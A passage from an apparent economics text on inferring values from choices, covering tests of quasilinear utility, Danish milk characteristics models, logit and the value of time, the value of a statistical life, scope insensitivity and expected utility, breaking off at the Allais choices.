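Switching from basket *t* to basket *s* is worth at most the extra cost at the prices of occasion *t*, because otherwise the shopper would have switched.

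If we add up the inequalities around any cycle of purchases, from the first to the second and so on back to the first, every *u* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is zero. The extra costs on the right must therefore add up to zero or more. This condition, *cyclical monotonicity*, is also sufficient. Sákovics (2013), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, proves this by constructing the utility numbers. One purchase is given a utility of 0, and the utility of any other is the lowest total extra cost of reaching it from there, either directly or through other purchases. A lowest total exists because no cycle has a negative total, so going round one can't reduce the sum.

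Brown and Calsamiglia (2005) proposed an equivalent test in *The Nonparametric Approach to Applied Welfare Analysis*. To see how it differs from GARP, suppose apples and pears cost 1 each and Dan buys 2 of each. Both prices then double, and he buys 3 of each. Dan passes GARP, because the second basket would have cost 6 on the first trip, when he spent only 4. But he fails this test, because the extra cost of the basket he didn't choose is 6 − 4 = 2 at the first prices and 8 − 12 = −4 at the second, which add up to −2. Dan turned down an extra apple and pear for a total of 2 on the first trip, so they were worth at most 2 to him, but he bought them for 4 on the second, so they were worth at least 4.

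Dan may have had a pay rise. His purchases fit a model in which money was worth at most half as much to him on the second trip, and they also fit additive separability between apples and pears. Sákovics nevertheless thinks analysts should replace GARP with the stricter test. He argues that everyday purchases are small relative to lifetime wealth, so the value of money should barely change over short periods. To allow for borrowing constraints, he suggests letting that value vary by about 20%, based on a year's interest on credit-card debt, but Dan would still fail the test. The argument seems weaker for people who cannot borrow at all, because money may be worth far more to them just before payday than just after.

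When a shopper's choices do pass the test for quasilinear utility, the analyst can put bounds on how much more one basket is worth to the shopper than another. Under GARP alone, the size of the gap in utility between Ben's two baskets was arbitrary. Under quasilinear utility, his May basket is worth between 1 and 5 units of money more to him than his June basket, because he paid 1 extra for it at May's prices and declined to pay 5 extra for it at June's.

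A money scale also allows us to measure interactions. Suppose the wine drinker would pay 30 for beef with red, 20 for beef with white, 27 for fish with white and 22 for fish with red. Replacing white with red adds 10 to the value of the beef meal and takes 5 off the fish meal. Two goods are *complements* in this sense if having one raises the value of the other, and *substitutes* if it lowers it. (Economists also use both words for the effect of one good's price on demand for another.)

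### Consumer surplus

Suppose someone would pay up to 3 for a first apple, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. At a price of 1.50 they buy two. The first is worth 1.50 more than it costs and the second 0.50 more, so their *consumer surplus*, the value of what they bought minus what they paid, is 2. If the price falls to 0.50, they buy three apples and their surplus is 2.50 + 1.50 + 0.50 = 4.50, so the price cut makes them 2.50 better off.

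This calculation relies on constant marginal utility of money. Suppose a shop charged the person a 2.50 entry fee for the lower price. Under quasilinear utility, they would still value the three apples at 3, 2 and 1, so they would still buy all three and end up exactly as well off as before the price cut. If the fee made money more valuable to them, they would give up more utility in paying it and might no longer want the third apple. The 2.50 would then be the wrong measure of what the cut was worth. Their demand for apples would also depend on how much money they had left, so an analyst couldn't treat the demand curve as a fixed schedule of what each apple is worth.

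Brown and Calsamiglia conclude that consumer surplus is a valid measure of welfare when purchases pass the quasilinear test. This conclusion applies to each person separately, because we can't tell from purchases whether an extra euro matters equally to a rich and a poor shopper.

Some questions about welfare can be answered without assuming quasilinearity. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2021), in *Revealed Price Preference*, observe that a shopper is better off at one set of prices than at another if the basket they bought at the second would have been cheaper at the first. Dan bought 3 apples and 3 pears for 12. At the earlier prices he could have bought the same fruit for 6 and spent the rest on something else, so he was better off at those prices. This reasoning works if the shopper prefers to spend less on the same goods, even if the strength of that preference varies, and if the comparisons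 never form a cycle. Dan passes this test, although he fails the quasilinear one.

### How often people fit the quasilinear model

Castillo and Freer tested quasilinearity by asking 65 undergraduates at Texas A&M University to transcribe tables from Peru's 1876 census. Each participant chose a contract from each of 20 menus. Each menu had ten contracts, which offered about $3 to $27 for completing 1 to 10 tables. The extra pay for each further table varied within and between menus. At the end, the researchers picked one menu at random, and the participant had to carry out the contract they had chosen from it. If someone's utility is quasilinear, a flat bonus shouldn't affect how many tables they take on, because only the extra pay for each further table matters.

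Only the 11 participants who chose the same number of tables every time passed any of the tests perfectly. Castillo and Freer therefore used the Houtman–Maks index to allow for mistakes, and set the pass mark at a score that few simulated participants choosing at random would reach. Fifty of the 65 participants passed the test for any increasing utility function, and 43 of those also passed the quasilinear test. Only 24 of the 43 still passed when utility also had to be concave. The standard version of the test requires concavity, so it would have made quasilinearity look much rarer.

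These results are encouraging for quasilinearity, but the tests were not very demanding. The 11 participants who never varied their choice counted as passing every test. Without them, 32 of 39 passed the quasilinear test, and 13 of those 32 also passed when concavity was required. A participant could pass even with about a third of their choices discarded. Nobody could earn more than $30, and Castillo and Freer think quasilinearity may be reasonable only for small changes in income. They acknowledge that studies of lottery winners and large subsidies suggest that income affects how much people work.

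### Goods as bundles of features

A utility function over goods gives no information about the value of a good that nobody has bought yet. *Characteristics models*, which William Gorman and Kelvin Lancaster developed in the 1950s and 1960s, address this by assuming that people value goods for their features. In the most common version, each unit of a good contains fixed amounts of each feature, and the amounts add up across goods, so two litres of milk contain twice as much fat as one. The value of the features need not be linear. The second unit of fat can be worth less than the first, and the value of one feature can depend on the amount of another.

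Blow, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Revealed preference analysis of characteristics models*, applied this idea to milk in Denmark. They described six kinds of milk by three features: fat content, whether the milk was organic, and a baseline they called "milkiness", which covers everything all milks share. If a household buys some of a particular milk, its price must equal the sum of what its features are worth to the household at the margin. If the household doesn't buy it, the price must be at least that high.

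Suppose a household buys three milks at the average prices in the data: conventional skimmed (0.1% fat) at 5.09 kroner a litre, conventional semi-skimmed (1.5% fat) at 5.34, and organic semi-skimmed at 6.51. At the time, 8 kroner were worth about a euro. A litre of the conventional semi-skimmed has 1.4 centilitres more fat than the skimmed and costs 0.25 kroner more, so a centilitre of fat is worth about 0.18 kroner to this household. The two semi-skimmed milks differ only in that one is organic, so being organic is worth 1.17 kroner a litre. Subtracting the value of the fat from the price of the skimmed milk leaves about 5.07 kroner for milkiness.

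Organic skimmed milk should be worth 5.09 + 1.17 = 6.26 kroner to the household. Its average price was 6.30, so the model predicts that the household won't buy it. The model can also value a milk that isn't yet on sale. *A nonparametric characteristics model of the demand for milk* (Andersen, Blow and colleagues, 2003), an earlier draft of the Danish study, proposed to do this for "mini-milk", a new conventional milk with 0.5% fat. It would be worth about 5.16 kroner a litre to the household above.

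Blow and colleagues used records from 2,500 households that scanned everything they bought in 1999 and 2000. They added up each household's milk purchases by month and tested each household separately, which allowed for completely different tastes between households. The records contained prices only for milks the household had bought, so the researchers first ran a lenient test, which lets the missing prices take any values that help the household pass. They then filled in the gaps with the median price in the same region and month.

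| Test | Some utility function over milks fits | Some utility function over the three features fits |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prices left open | 94% | 76% |
| Missing prices filled in | 71% | 60% |

Most households that fitted any stable utility function over milks therefore also fitted one with only three features. For 1,385 households, the researchers could calculate exact values for at least some features in some months. On average, milkiness was worth 5.10 kroner a litre, each centilitre of fat another 0.43, and organic production another 0.99. Almost 17% of the values for organic production were negative, as were just under 10% of those for fat. This is consistent with the model, since someone can dislike fat and still want the milk. The averages are not representative of Danish households, because a household that buys only one kind of milk does not reveal how it divides the price among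 the features.

It is less clear that households think in terms of these features. Polisson (2011), in *Goods versus Characteristics*, ran a similar comparison on British households, with three kinds of milk and two features. The characteristics model had a higher average Selten score than the model with separate goods, but Polisson found that its advantage came entirely from having fewer dimensions. Another way of reducing three goods to two dimensions might have done as well.

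The analyst also chooses the list of features. The Danish model assumes that milk with 3.5% fat tastes like a blend of the thinner milks, and that organic production matters in proportion to the number of litres. If a household fails the test, the analyst can attribute the failure to a feature missing from the data, such as quality. Blow and colleagues prove that if a household buys every good in every period, any record that satisfies GARP will fit the model once enough unobserved features are added. At that point there may be as many features as goods, and the model no longer simplifies anything.

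### An experiment in which more was worth less

All the forms in the table assume that adding something worth having to a basket makes the basket better. *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (List, 2002) tested this assumption in a sports card market. List auctioned ten baseball cards to some people, and the same ten plus three in poor condition to others. The three extra cards still had some market value, and bidders used their own money. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* (Alevy, List and Adamowicz, 2010) reports that people who were not professional dealers bid an average of $4.85 for the ten cards and $3.06 for the thirteen.

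One explanation is that the poor cards made bidders suspicious of the others. List had tried to prevent this by using cards that an independent company had graded for quality. Alevy and colleagues repeated the experiment at a card show in Orlando, Florida, using the same cards but hiding the grades. Price guides valued the set of ten cards at about $15 and the set of thirteen at about $18. In the auction, everyone whose bid ranked above a randomly chosen position paid the bid in that position, so bidders had no reason to bid more or less than the cards were worth to them. Some participants saw only one set, while others saw both side by side and bid on each.

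| Average bid | Ten cards | Thirteen cards |
|---|---|---|
| Non-dealers, one set at a time | $4.05 | $1.82 |
| Non-dealers, side by side | $2.89 | $3.32 |
| Dealers, one set at a time | $3.52 | $3.36 |
| Dealers, side by side | $3.21 | $3.48 |

If card values add up, the three poor cards were worth −$2.23 to non-dealers who saw one set and +$0.43 to those who saw both. The negative value is hard to believe because a buyer could throw the extra cards away, and no fixed set of card values can produce both numbers. Dealers showed no significant difference when they saw one set at a time, which suggests that market experience helps.

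Suspicion about quality probably explains part of the result, since bids for the ten cards exceeded bids for the thirteen by 58% when bidders had grades and by more than 120% when they didn't. But it can't easily explain all of it, because bidders in List's original experiment had the same grades whether they saw one set or both, yet they bid more for the thirteen cards when they could compare the sets. Alevy and colleagues think that people who see one set have little sense of what a given number of cards is worth, so the visibly poor cards strongly affect their judgement. A side-by-side comparison makes it obvious that the thirteen cards include all of the ten.

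The psychologist Christopher Hsee had found the same pattern with hypothetical purchases of dinnerware. People who saw only one set put a higher price on 24 intact pieces than on a 40-piece set that contained the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and 9 broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. In both experiments, an analyst who saw only the isolated valuations would conclude that the extra items lowered the set's value, while one who saw only the comparisons would conclude that they raised it.

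### The case for sums and the case against them

Additive models need far fewer numbers than models with interactions. If a product has ten features that can each be present or absent, an additive model needs ten weights. Allowing every pair of features to interact adds another 45 numbers, and a separate value for every combination requires 1,023. Few people make enough choices for us to estimate that many values. An additive model can also make predictions about combinations that nobody has chosen, such as a new kind of milk, which a model with a separate value for every combination can't do.

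The objection is that many things people value don't split into parts that each contribute separately. A tent without poles doesn't keep most of its value. Multiplying the values of the parts doesn't solve this: taking logs turns the product into a sum, as we saw, but not when a missing part makes the rest worthless. A camper cares whether the groundsheet is waterproof only if they have poles. Their ranking of groundsheets depends on the poles, so preferential independence fails and no sum of separate values will fit their preferences.

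An analyst could defend the additive model by choosing the parts differently. If the whole tent counts as one part and the stove as another, their values may well add up. The wine drinker's preferences also fit the model if "beef with red" counts as a single good. This often works, but the analyst has to know which things interact before deciding where to split. And if the analyst keeps combining parts until the whole camping trip is a single part, the model can no longer predict the value of a new combination.

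Rejecting additivity also does not make someone incoherent. The wine drinker's ranking is transitive, and nobody could exploit it by leading them through a cycle of trades. Some theorems derive weighted sums from choices among lotteries, but those sums are over the possible outcomes of a gamble. They don't imply that the value of each outcome is a sum over the things it contains.

Adding up separate effects is most reliable for small changes. If utility is smooth, the effect of slightly more fat and slightly more milk is close to the sum of the two separate effects, even if fat and milk interact. The approximation usually gets worse the further the new bundle is from the ones the person chose. Mini-milk lies between two milks that Danish households already bought, so its predicted value is probably about right. A prediction for a milk with 10% fat would be much riskier.

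An analyst who suspects that two features interact can test this by asking people to choose between combinations of them. The wine drinker would make two choices, one between the wines with beef and one between them with fish. If the preference reverses, no additive model will fit. If it doesn't, the features could still interact, because someone might prefer red with both but care about it much more with beef. To detect that, the analyst also needs to measure how much money, or how much of something else, the person would give up for red with each dish.

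## Estimating unit values from noisy choices and scaling them up

Suppose a commuter can take a free road or a toll road that is 10 minutes faster and costs $1. Over 100 working days, she takes the toll road 56 times and the free road 44. If she strictly preferred one road, she would take it every day. Exact indifference could explain the split, but then she would always take the toll road at $0.99 and never at $1.01, which is hard to believe.

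Random utility models account for noisy choices by adding a random part to each option's utility. Analysts use these models to estimate the value of one unit of something, such as a minute of travel, and often then multiply that value by thousands or millions of units.

### From Thurstone to logit

The idea comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person's impression of an item varies slightly around a fixed average each time they judge it. He used the idea to measure, among other things, how serious students thought various crimes were. In the simplest version of his model, the impressions are independent and follow normal curves with the same spread, so the share of judgements favouring one item over another depends only on the gap between their two averages.

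Suppose 69% of judgements rate arson as worse than burglary, and 69% rate burglary as worse than smuggling. On a normal curve, 69% corresponds to a gap of half a standard deviation. The two gaps add up to one standard deviation between arson and smuggling, so the model predicts that 84% of judgements will rate arson as worse than smuggling.

This seems to give the distance between two options as well as their ranking, though Rothbard thought choices could never reveal that distance. The result depends on assuming that people's impressions vary by the same amount for every item. If their impressions of smuggling vary more than their impressions of arson, the same percentages imply a different distance.

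Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, *s*, and the probability that A beats B is *s*(A)/(*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Odds therefore multiply, so if arson beats burglary at odds of 9 to 4 and burglary beats smuggling at the same odds, arson beats smuggling at odds of 81 to 16, which is again 84%. Duncan Luce extended this rule to choices among more than two options in 1959.

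The economist Daniel McFadden, who recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and Jacob Marschak, linked these probabilities to the features of the options. In his *logit* model, the utility of option *i* is

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ, where Vᵢ = *w*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + …

The *x*s are the amounts of each feature, the *w*s are their weights, and εᵢ is the random part, or noise. The person chooses the option with the highest U. McFadden assumed that the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. The probability of choosing option *i* is then

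Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths exp(V). The formula for V is linear aggregation. Analysts can add curves and interactions to it, but most start with the weighted sum.

### The value of a minute

Suppose the weights are −0.05 per minute and −0.25 per dollar. The toll road saves 10 minutes, which adds 0.5 to V, and costs 1 dollar, which subtracts 0.25. Its V is therefore 0.25 higher than the alternative's, so the commuter takes it with probability exp(0.25)/(exp(0.25) + 1), or about 56%.

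A minute is worth 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 dollars to her, so an hour is worth 12 dollars. If the toll were 2 dollars, the time saved would be worth as much to her as the toll, and she would take each road on half her trips.

An analyst has to estimate these weights from the choices, usually by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. With two tolls, we can calculate them by hand. According to the logit formula, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the toll road equals the amount by which its V exceeds the other road's. At a toll of 1 dollar she takes it 56.2% of the time, so the log odds are 0.25. Suppose that at 3 dollars she takes it 43.8% of the time, so the log odds are −0.25. The extra 2 dollars lowered the log odds by 0.5, which gives a weight of −0.25 per dollar. The 1 dollar toll therefore lowers V by 0.25, so 10 minutes must be worth 0.5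 for the log odds to be 0.25.

The same percentages could come from people who differ in their tastes but each always make the same choice. McFadden's explanation in Access Magazine starts from this spread of tastes, with the costs of the options setting the point where people switch. On this interpretation, 56% of commuters would always pay 1 dollar for the toll road and the other 44% never would. If each person chooses only once, we can't tell from the data which interpretation is right.

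With these weights, 38% of choices would go to the slower road even if the toll on the faster one were zero. Presumably few of these commuters prefer a longer trip, but the slower road may pass a school or have better views. The analyst didn't record these features, so the model includes their value in its noise term.

A logit model can still predict well. Before the San Francisco area's BART railway opened in the 1970s, McFadden's team forecast that 6.3% of commuters would use it. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. An accurate total doesn't confirm the model's individual weights, though, since errors in several of them can cancel out.

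### Noise that looks like a difference in values

Doubling both V and the noise would leave every choice the same, so analysts cannot use choices to estimate the size of the noise separately from the size of the weights. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* represents the noise with a scale parameter that multiplies every weight. Analysts can estimate only the product of this parameter and each weight, so they usually set the parameter to 1. The estimated weights are then larger when there is less noise.

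A second commuter has estimated weights of −0.10 per minute and −0.50 per dollar, and she takes the toll road 62% of the time. An hour is worth 12 dollars to both commuters, so comparing only their weights on minutes would wrongly suggest that she cares about time twice as much as the first. Her weights may be larger just because her choices are less affected by things the analyst left out. Taking the ratio of two weights removes the scale, which is why analysts report values in money.

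Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that many of them were overlooking this. They proposed a test for whether a single multiplier can account for the difference between two sets of weights. A single multiplier works for our two commuters, because doubling the first set gives the second. A third commuter with weights of −0.10 and −0.25, who values an hour at 24 dollars, would fail the test because no multiplier fits both weights.

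When noise and tastes both vary between people, they are impossible to separate. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give the example of people buying efficient appliances. Those who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans because they like financial incentives in general. But people whose choices depend little on unrecorded factors would also have large weights on both. A third group may want rebates because they dislike borrowing, which lowers the correlation. An estimated correlation of 0.3 between the two weights would combine all three effects, and the choices don't show how much comes from each.

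Some researchers disagree. Fiebig and colleagues, in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), describe the view that much apparent variation in tastes is really variation in noise. They compared several models on ten data sets, and those that let the noise level vary fitted better on standard criteria. Hess and Train reply that these models' estimate of variation in noise also picks up any other correlation between the weights. This seems right, because a better fit shows that people's weights tend to rise and fall together, but not why.

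The problem also affects comparisons between settings. If someone answers the last questions of a long survey carelessly, the weights estimated from those answers all shrink towards zero, and the person seems to care less about everything than they did earlier in the survey.

### Red buses and blue buses

In the logit formula, the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), which doesn't depend on which other options are available. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA).

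Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The city then paints half of its buses blue, and nobody cares about the colour. We would expect half of the commuters to keep driving. But the model now has three options with the same V, so it predicts that only a third will drive. Betancourt (2026) covers this example as the blue bus/red bus problem in *Discrete Choice Modeling*.

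The mistake also affects estimates of value. Under logit, the average utility of the best available option is the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ), plus a constant. Economists often use changes in this quantity, the *log-sum*, to measure changes in welfare. When the number of equally good options rises from two to three, the log-sum rises by log 1.5, or about 0.41. At a weight of 0.25 per dollar, the blue paint would be worth $1.62 per trip to every commuter. This happens because the model gives the blue bus its own independent noise, which adds another chance that some option will be unusually attractive.

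In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They replaced the Gumbel noise with noise that can be correlated between options, so an unrecorded factor that attracts someone to the red bus can also attract them to the blue one. Another solution is *mixed logit*, in which the weights vary between people. If some commuters strongly prefer buses and others strongly prefer cars, the blue bus takes most of its passengers from the red one.

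Hess and Train note that mixed logit can approximate any pattern of choice probabilities as closely as the analyst likes. The restrictions then come from the distribution of tastes the analyst assumes, which is usually a standard one picked partly for convenience.

The log-sum formula also assumes that an extra dollar always adds the same utility. Bhattacharya (2018), in *Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice*, developed a method that allows any effect of income and any variation in tastes. He applied it to data on how people choose between ways of fishing. His estimates of what price changes were worth varied much less with income than the log-sum estimates did, and in the opposite direction, so the two methods led to different conclusions about whether richer or poorer people were more affected.

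### Bounds in place of random errors

Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, first assumes that choices contain no noise. If a commuter pays 1 dollar to save 10 minutes, an hour is worth at least 6 dollars to her. If she refuses to pay 3 dollars for the same saving, an hour is worth at most 18 dollars to her. Each choice adds an inequality like these. A *linear program*, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under such limits, then gives the highest and lowest values that fit all the inequalities.

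Suppose she also once refuses to pay 50 cents to save 10 minutes, which implies that an hour is worth at most 3 dollars. No value fits all three choices. Banzhaf then brings the errors back, but makes them as small as possible. Here it is enough to suppose that she misjudged prices by a total of 50 cents. The errors play the same role as the efficiency adjustments in the CCEI. Banzhaf points out that we can't tell from choices whether the errors represent passing tastes or mistakes.

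The full method doesn't need V to be linear. Banzhaf used it to value a programme to reverse acid rain damage in the southern Appalachian mountains. In a survey, 1,512 residents each made six choices between doing nothing and one or two versions of the programme, which differed in cost and in how much they would help streams, forests and birds. The table shows three models' estimates of what one set of improvements was worth per year to the average household. The second column includes people's liking or dislike for doing nothing.

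| Model | Ignoring any taste for the status quo | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, same tastes for everyone | $52 | $21 |
| Mixed logit | $49 | $77 |
| Banzhaf's bounds | $44 to $210 | −$282 to $223 |

Each logit model gives a single estimate, but the estimates vary from $21 to $77 depending on how the analyst models tastes. Banzhaf's range in the first column is wide, and his range in the second doesn't even show whether the average household wants the programme. He argues that wide bounds are a more honest account of what the data can support.

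The errors in Banzhaf's model averaged about $0.75, compared to about $75 in the mixed logit, and 88% of households needed none. But six choices among two or three options give a household few chances to contradict itself, so this is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who always takes the toll road, however high the toll, also reveals no upper limit, so he suggests that the analyst impose an assumed one.

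Banzhaf then scales up the value per household to the region's 13.3 million households. The lower bound of $44 implies that the improvements are worth $10.4 billion in total, and the upper bound implies nearly five times as much. Both totals assume that households outside the survey place the same average value on the improvements as those in it.

### Multiplying minutes and risks

If a new junction saves a million commuters 1 minute each per day, and an hour is worth 12 dollars, the saving is worth 200,000 dollars a day. The 12 dollars came from choices about 10 minutes, so this calculation assumes that 1 minute is worth a tenth as much as 10 minutes. That could be too high if people can't do anything useful with an extra minute, or too low for someone about to miss a train. The value can also depend on how people spend the minute. The US Department of Transportation (2025) sets special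 values for time spent walking and waiting, which people tend to dislike more than sitting in a vehicle.

The same kind of multiplication puts a money value on preventing deaths. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept 1,000 dollars a year to do a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they receive 10 million dollars, and on average one of them dies. The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the payment divided by the risk:

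VSL = 1,000 / 0.0001 = 10 million dollars.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people exchange money for small changes in their risk of death, so a VSL of 10 million dollars doesn't mean that anyone agreed to die for that amount. Economists usually estimate it by comparing wages in more and less dangerous jobs, after adjusting for education, industry and other things that affect pay.

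Applying the figure to a new safety rule assumes, among other things, that the value is the same for everyone. Suppose half of the 10,000 workers would do the job for 500 dollars and the other half would want 1,500. An employer who needs only 5,000 workers can pay 500, and an analyst would infer a VSL of 5 million dollars, although the average across all the workers is 10 million. Wages mostly reflect the people who mind the danger least, while a road safety rule also protects those who mind it most, along with children and pensioners who earn no wage.

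The value per unit of risk must also stay the same as the risk gets bigger. A worker who accepts 1,000 dollars for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would, by multiplication, accept 1 million dollars for a 1-in-10 risk. Many people would refuse, and most would refuse any amount for certain death. Someone with 200,000 dollars also can't pay the implied 10 million to save their own life.

A single VSL also doesn't account for the risk that people already face. If money would be worth nothing to them after death, a dollar is worth only half as much on average to someone with a 50% chance of dying this year as to someone who is sure to survive. The person at higher risk should therefore be willing to pay about twice as much for the same small reduction in risk.

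Richer people also pay more for safety. In a 2003 review of studies from around the world, Viscusi and Aldy estimated that the VSL rises by 5–6% when income rises by 10%. Agencies still tend to apply one value to everyone in a country. A single value describes people's choices poorly, but it avoids spending more to protect rich passengers than poor ones.

### Official values and how much estimates vary

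The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* set the VSL at $9.1 million for 2012. The department now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The 56% increase comes entirely from adjusting the old figure for prices and real incomes, not from new evidence about choices. The adjustment relies on the weaker form of stability, in which values change predictably. The department's formula assumes that the VSL grows in proportion to income, which is faster than Viscusi and Aldy estimated. Britain's official value for preventing a road death, which comes from surveys rather than wages, is only a little over £2 million.

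The estimates behind such figures vary widely. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based its traditional value on 26 studies, whose estimates ranged from under $1 million to almost $20 million in 2006 dollars, with an average of $7.4 million. Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between groups of workers, and some reflects differences in data and methods.

Researchers may also be less likely to publish estimates that are negative or close to zero. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles estimated in 2012 that correcting for this would cut the average VSL from wage studies by 70–80%. Viscusi replied in 2015 that studies using a newer and more accurate census of workplace deaths still give high values after correction, and that the figures used by US agencies fall within those studies' margins of error. The newer data seem preferable, since errors in measuring risk tend to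 hide its effect on wages. Even so, an average of published estimates is likely to be too high.

Any error in the unit value produces the same percentage error in the total. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) puts the EPA's VSL at roughly $11.7 million and reports an agency projection that a limit on fine particles could prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032. Multiplying the two gives about $53 billion. A VSL 70–80% lower would give $11–16 billion.

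In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency explained that its old practice had suggested more certainty than was warranted. Critics said that the EPA now valued life at zero. A spokesperson replied in The Daily Beast that choosing not to monetise an effect doesn't mean refusing to value it.

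In a sum of costs and benefits, though, leaving out an amount has the same effect as entering zero. Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to report a range, as Banzhaf does, and the bottom of that range would rarely be zero. The practical effects may be narrower than the headlines suggested because the Clean Air Act, as Mondaq notes, requires the agency to set its limits without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits.

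### Paying for 2,000 birds or 200,000

A constant unit value implies that a hundred times as much of something is worth a hundred times as much. In 1993 Desvousges and colleagues published a survey that tested this for wildlife by asking people how much their household would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds to keep migrating birds from drowning. Each group of respondents read a different figure for how many birds the nets would save a year.

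| Birds saved | Average stated payment | Payment per 1,000 birds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $40.00 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $3.90 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $0.44 |

The average hardly changed. Researchers call this *scope insensitivity*. An analyst who took the value per bird from the first group would conclude that saving 200,000 birds was worth $8,000 to each household, about 90 times the average amount households in the third group said they would pay.

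These are stated preferences. Nobody had to pay, and few people have ever bought protection for birds, so the result doesn't show that commuters or workers ignore amounts when they spend their own money. Exxon funded the study, which came out of a dispute after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill over whether surveys like this should count in court.

Michael Hanemann, who defended such surveys, pointed out in 1994 that the questionnaire also gave the number of birds as a share of the population. The three shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Someone who cares whether the species thrives, and not about each bird, could reasonably treat these shares as nearly the same.

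Diminishing returns are another possible explanation, but they would have to be extreme. If the first 2,000 birds are worth $80, the next 198,000 would together have to be worth only $8.

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and state an amount that reflects how strongly they feel about that image, so the amount doesn't depend on the number of birds. People may instead be paying for the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. In either case, the $80 is not a price for 2,000 birds, so dividing it by 2,000 doesn't give the value of one bird.

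Other surveys have had better results. In 1997 Richard Carson reviewed more than 30 studies that had asked separate groups about different amounts, and found that in most of them people would pay significantly more for larger amounts. This is good evidence that respondents don't always ignore quantity. But with a large enough sample, a survey would pass such a test even if people would pay $80 for 2,000 birds and $100 for 200,000, so passing doesn't justify multiplying a value per bird by the number of birds.

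Small risks of death provide a stricter test. A cut of 2 in 10,000 should be worth almost exactly twice as much as a cut of 1 in 10,000, because both the risks and the payments are too small for diminishing returns to matter. Hammitt and Graham found in 1999 that the amounts people stated in surveys usually rose by much less. If someone would pay $500 for the smaller cut and $600 for the larger one, their VSL is $5 million according to the first answer and $3 million according to the second. Wage studies don't rely on hypothetical answers, but when analysts fit a straight line through wages and risks, they assume that value is proportional to risk instead of testing whether it is.

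## Adding up value across chances and across time

Someone who buys insurance or pays into a pension is choosing among outcomes that may never happen or that lie years away. To infer values from such choices, economists usually assume that the value of the whole is a weighted sum. *Expected utility* weights the utility of each outcome by its probability:

EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

*Discounted utility* weights the utility of each period by its delay:

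DU = *u*(*x*₀) + *δu*(*x*₁) + *δ*²*u*(*x*₂) + …

Here *δ* is the *discount factor*, a number no greater than 1. In *New developments in revealed preference theory*, Echenique (2019) handles both sums by treating money in each possible situation, or at each date, as a separate good. Both models are then additively separable across goods, with the extra restriction that the same function *u* applies to every good.

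### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Suppose someone's utility for money is its square root, and a coin toss will give them $100 or nothing. The expected utility is half of 10, or 5, which equals the utility of a certain $25. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 100% would double the expected utility, but raising the prize from $100 to $200 would increase it by only 41%. This is because expected utility is linear in probability but doesn't have to be linear in money. Only someone whose utility is also linear in money, whom economists call *risk neutral*, would value this gamble at its average payout of $50.

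Linearity in probability comes from the *independence axiom*. For any three lotteries L, M and N and any probability *p* above zero, the axiom requires that a person prefers L to M if and only if they prefer a lottery that gives L with probability *p* and otherwise N to one that gives M with probability *p* and otherwise N. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

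The case for independence is stronger than the case for additivity across goods. Wine and food can interact because people have them together, but nobody gets two outcomes of the same lottery, so if a coin lands heads, what tails would have paid seems irrelevant.

Like additive values for goods, the utilities in the theorem are unique once the analyst picks a zero and a unit, so their differences can be compared. If someone is indifferent between $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, going from $0 to $25 adds as much utility as going from $25 to $100. Rothbard could still object that this measures the person's attitude to gambles, not how much they enjoy the money.

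An analyst can use purchases to test expected utility. Suppose Eva buys tickets on a fair coin toss, and each ticket pays a dollar if the coin lands on the side she picked. When heads tickets cost 1 token and tails tickets cost 2, she buys 4 heads tickets and 2 tails tickets. When heads tickets cost 2 tokens and tails tickets cost 3, she buys 5 heads tickets and 1 tails ticket. Her choices satisfy GARP because her first basket would have cost 14 tokens on the second occasion, when she spent 13.

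But no expected utility function with diminishing returns fits both purchases. If she could buy fractions of a ticket, her first purchase implies that an extra dollar was worth half as much to her when she had 4 dollars as when she had 2. Her second implies that it was worth two thirds as much when she had 5 as when she had 1. But with diminishing returns, the second ratio can't be higher than the first. Echenique explains that, for a biased coin, the analyst divides each price by the probability of that side and then runs the same test.

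### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In the usual version, someone chooses first between options A and B, then between C and D, where the payoff depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

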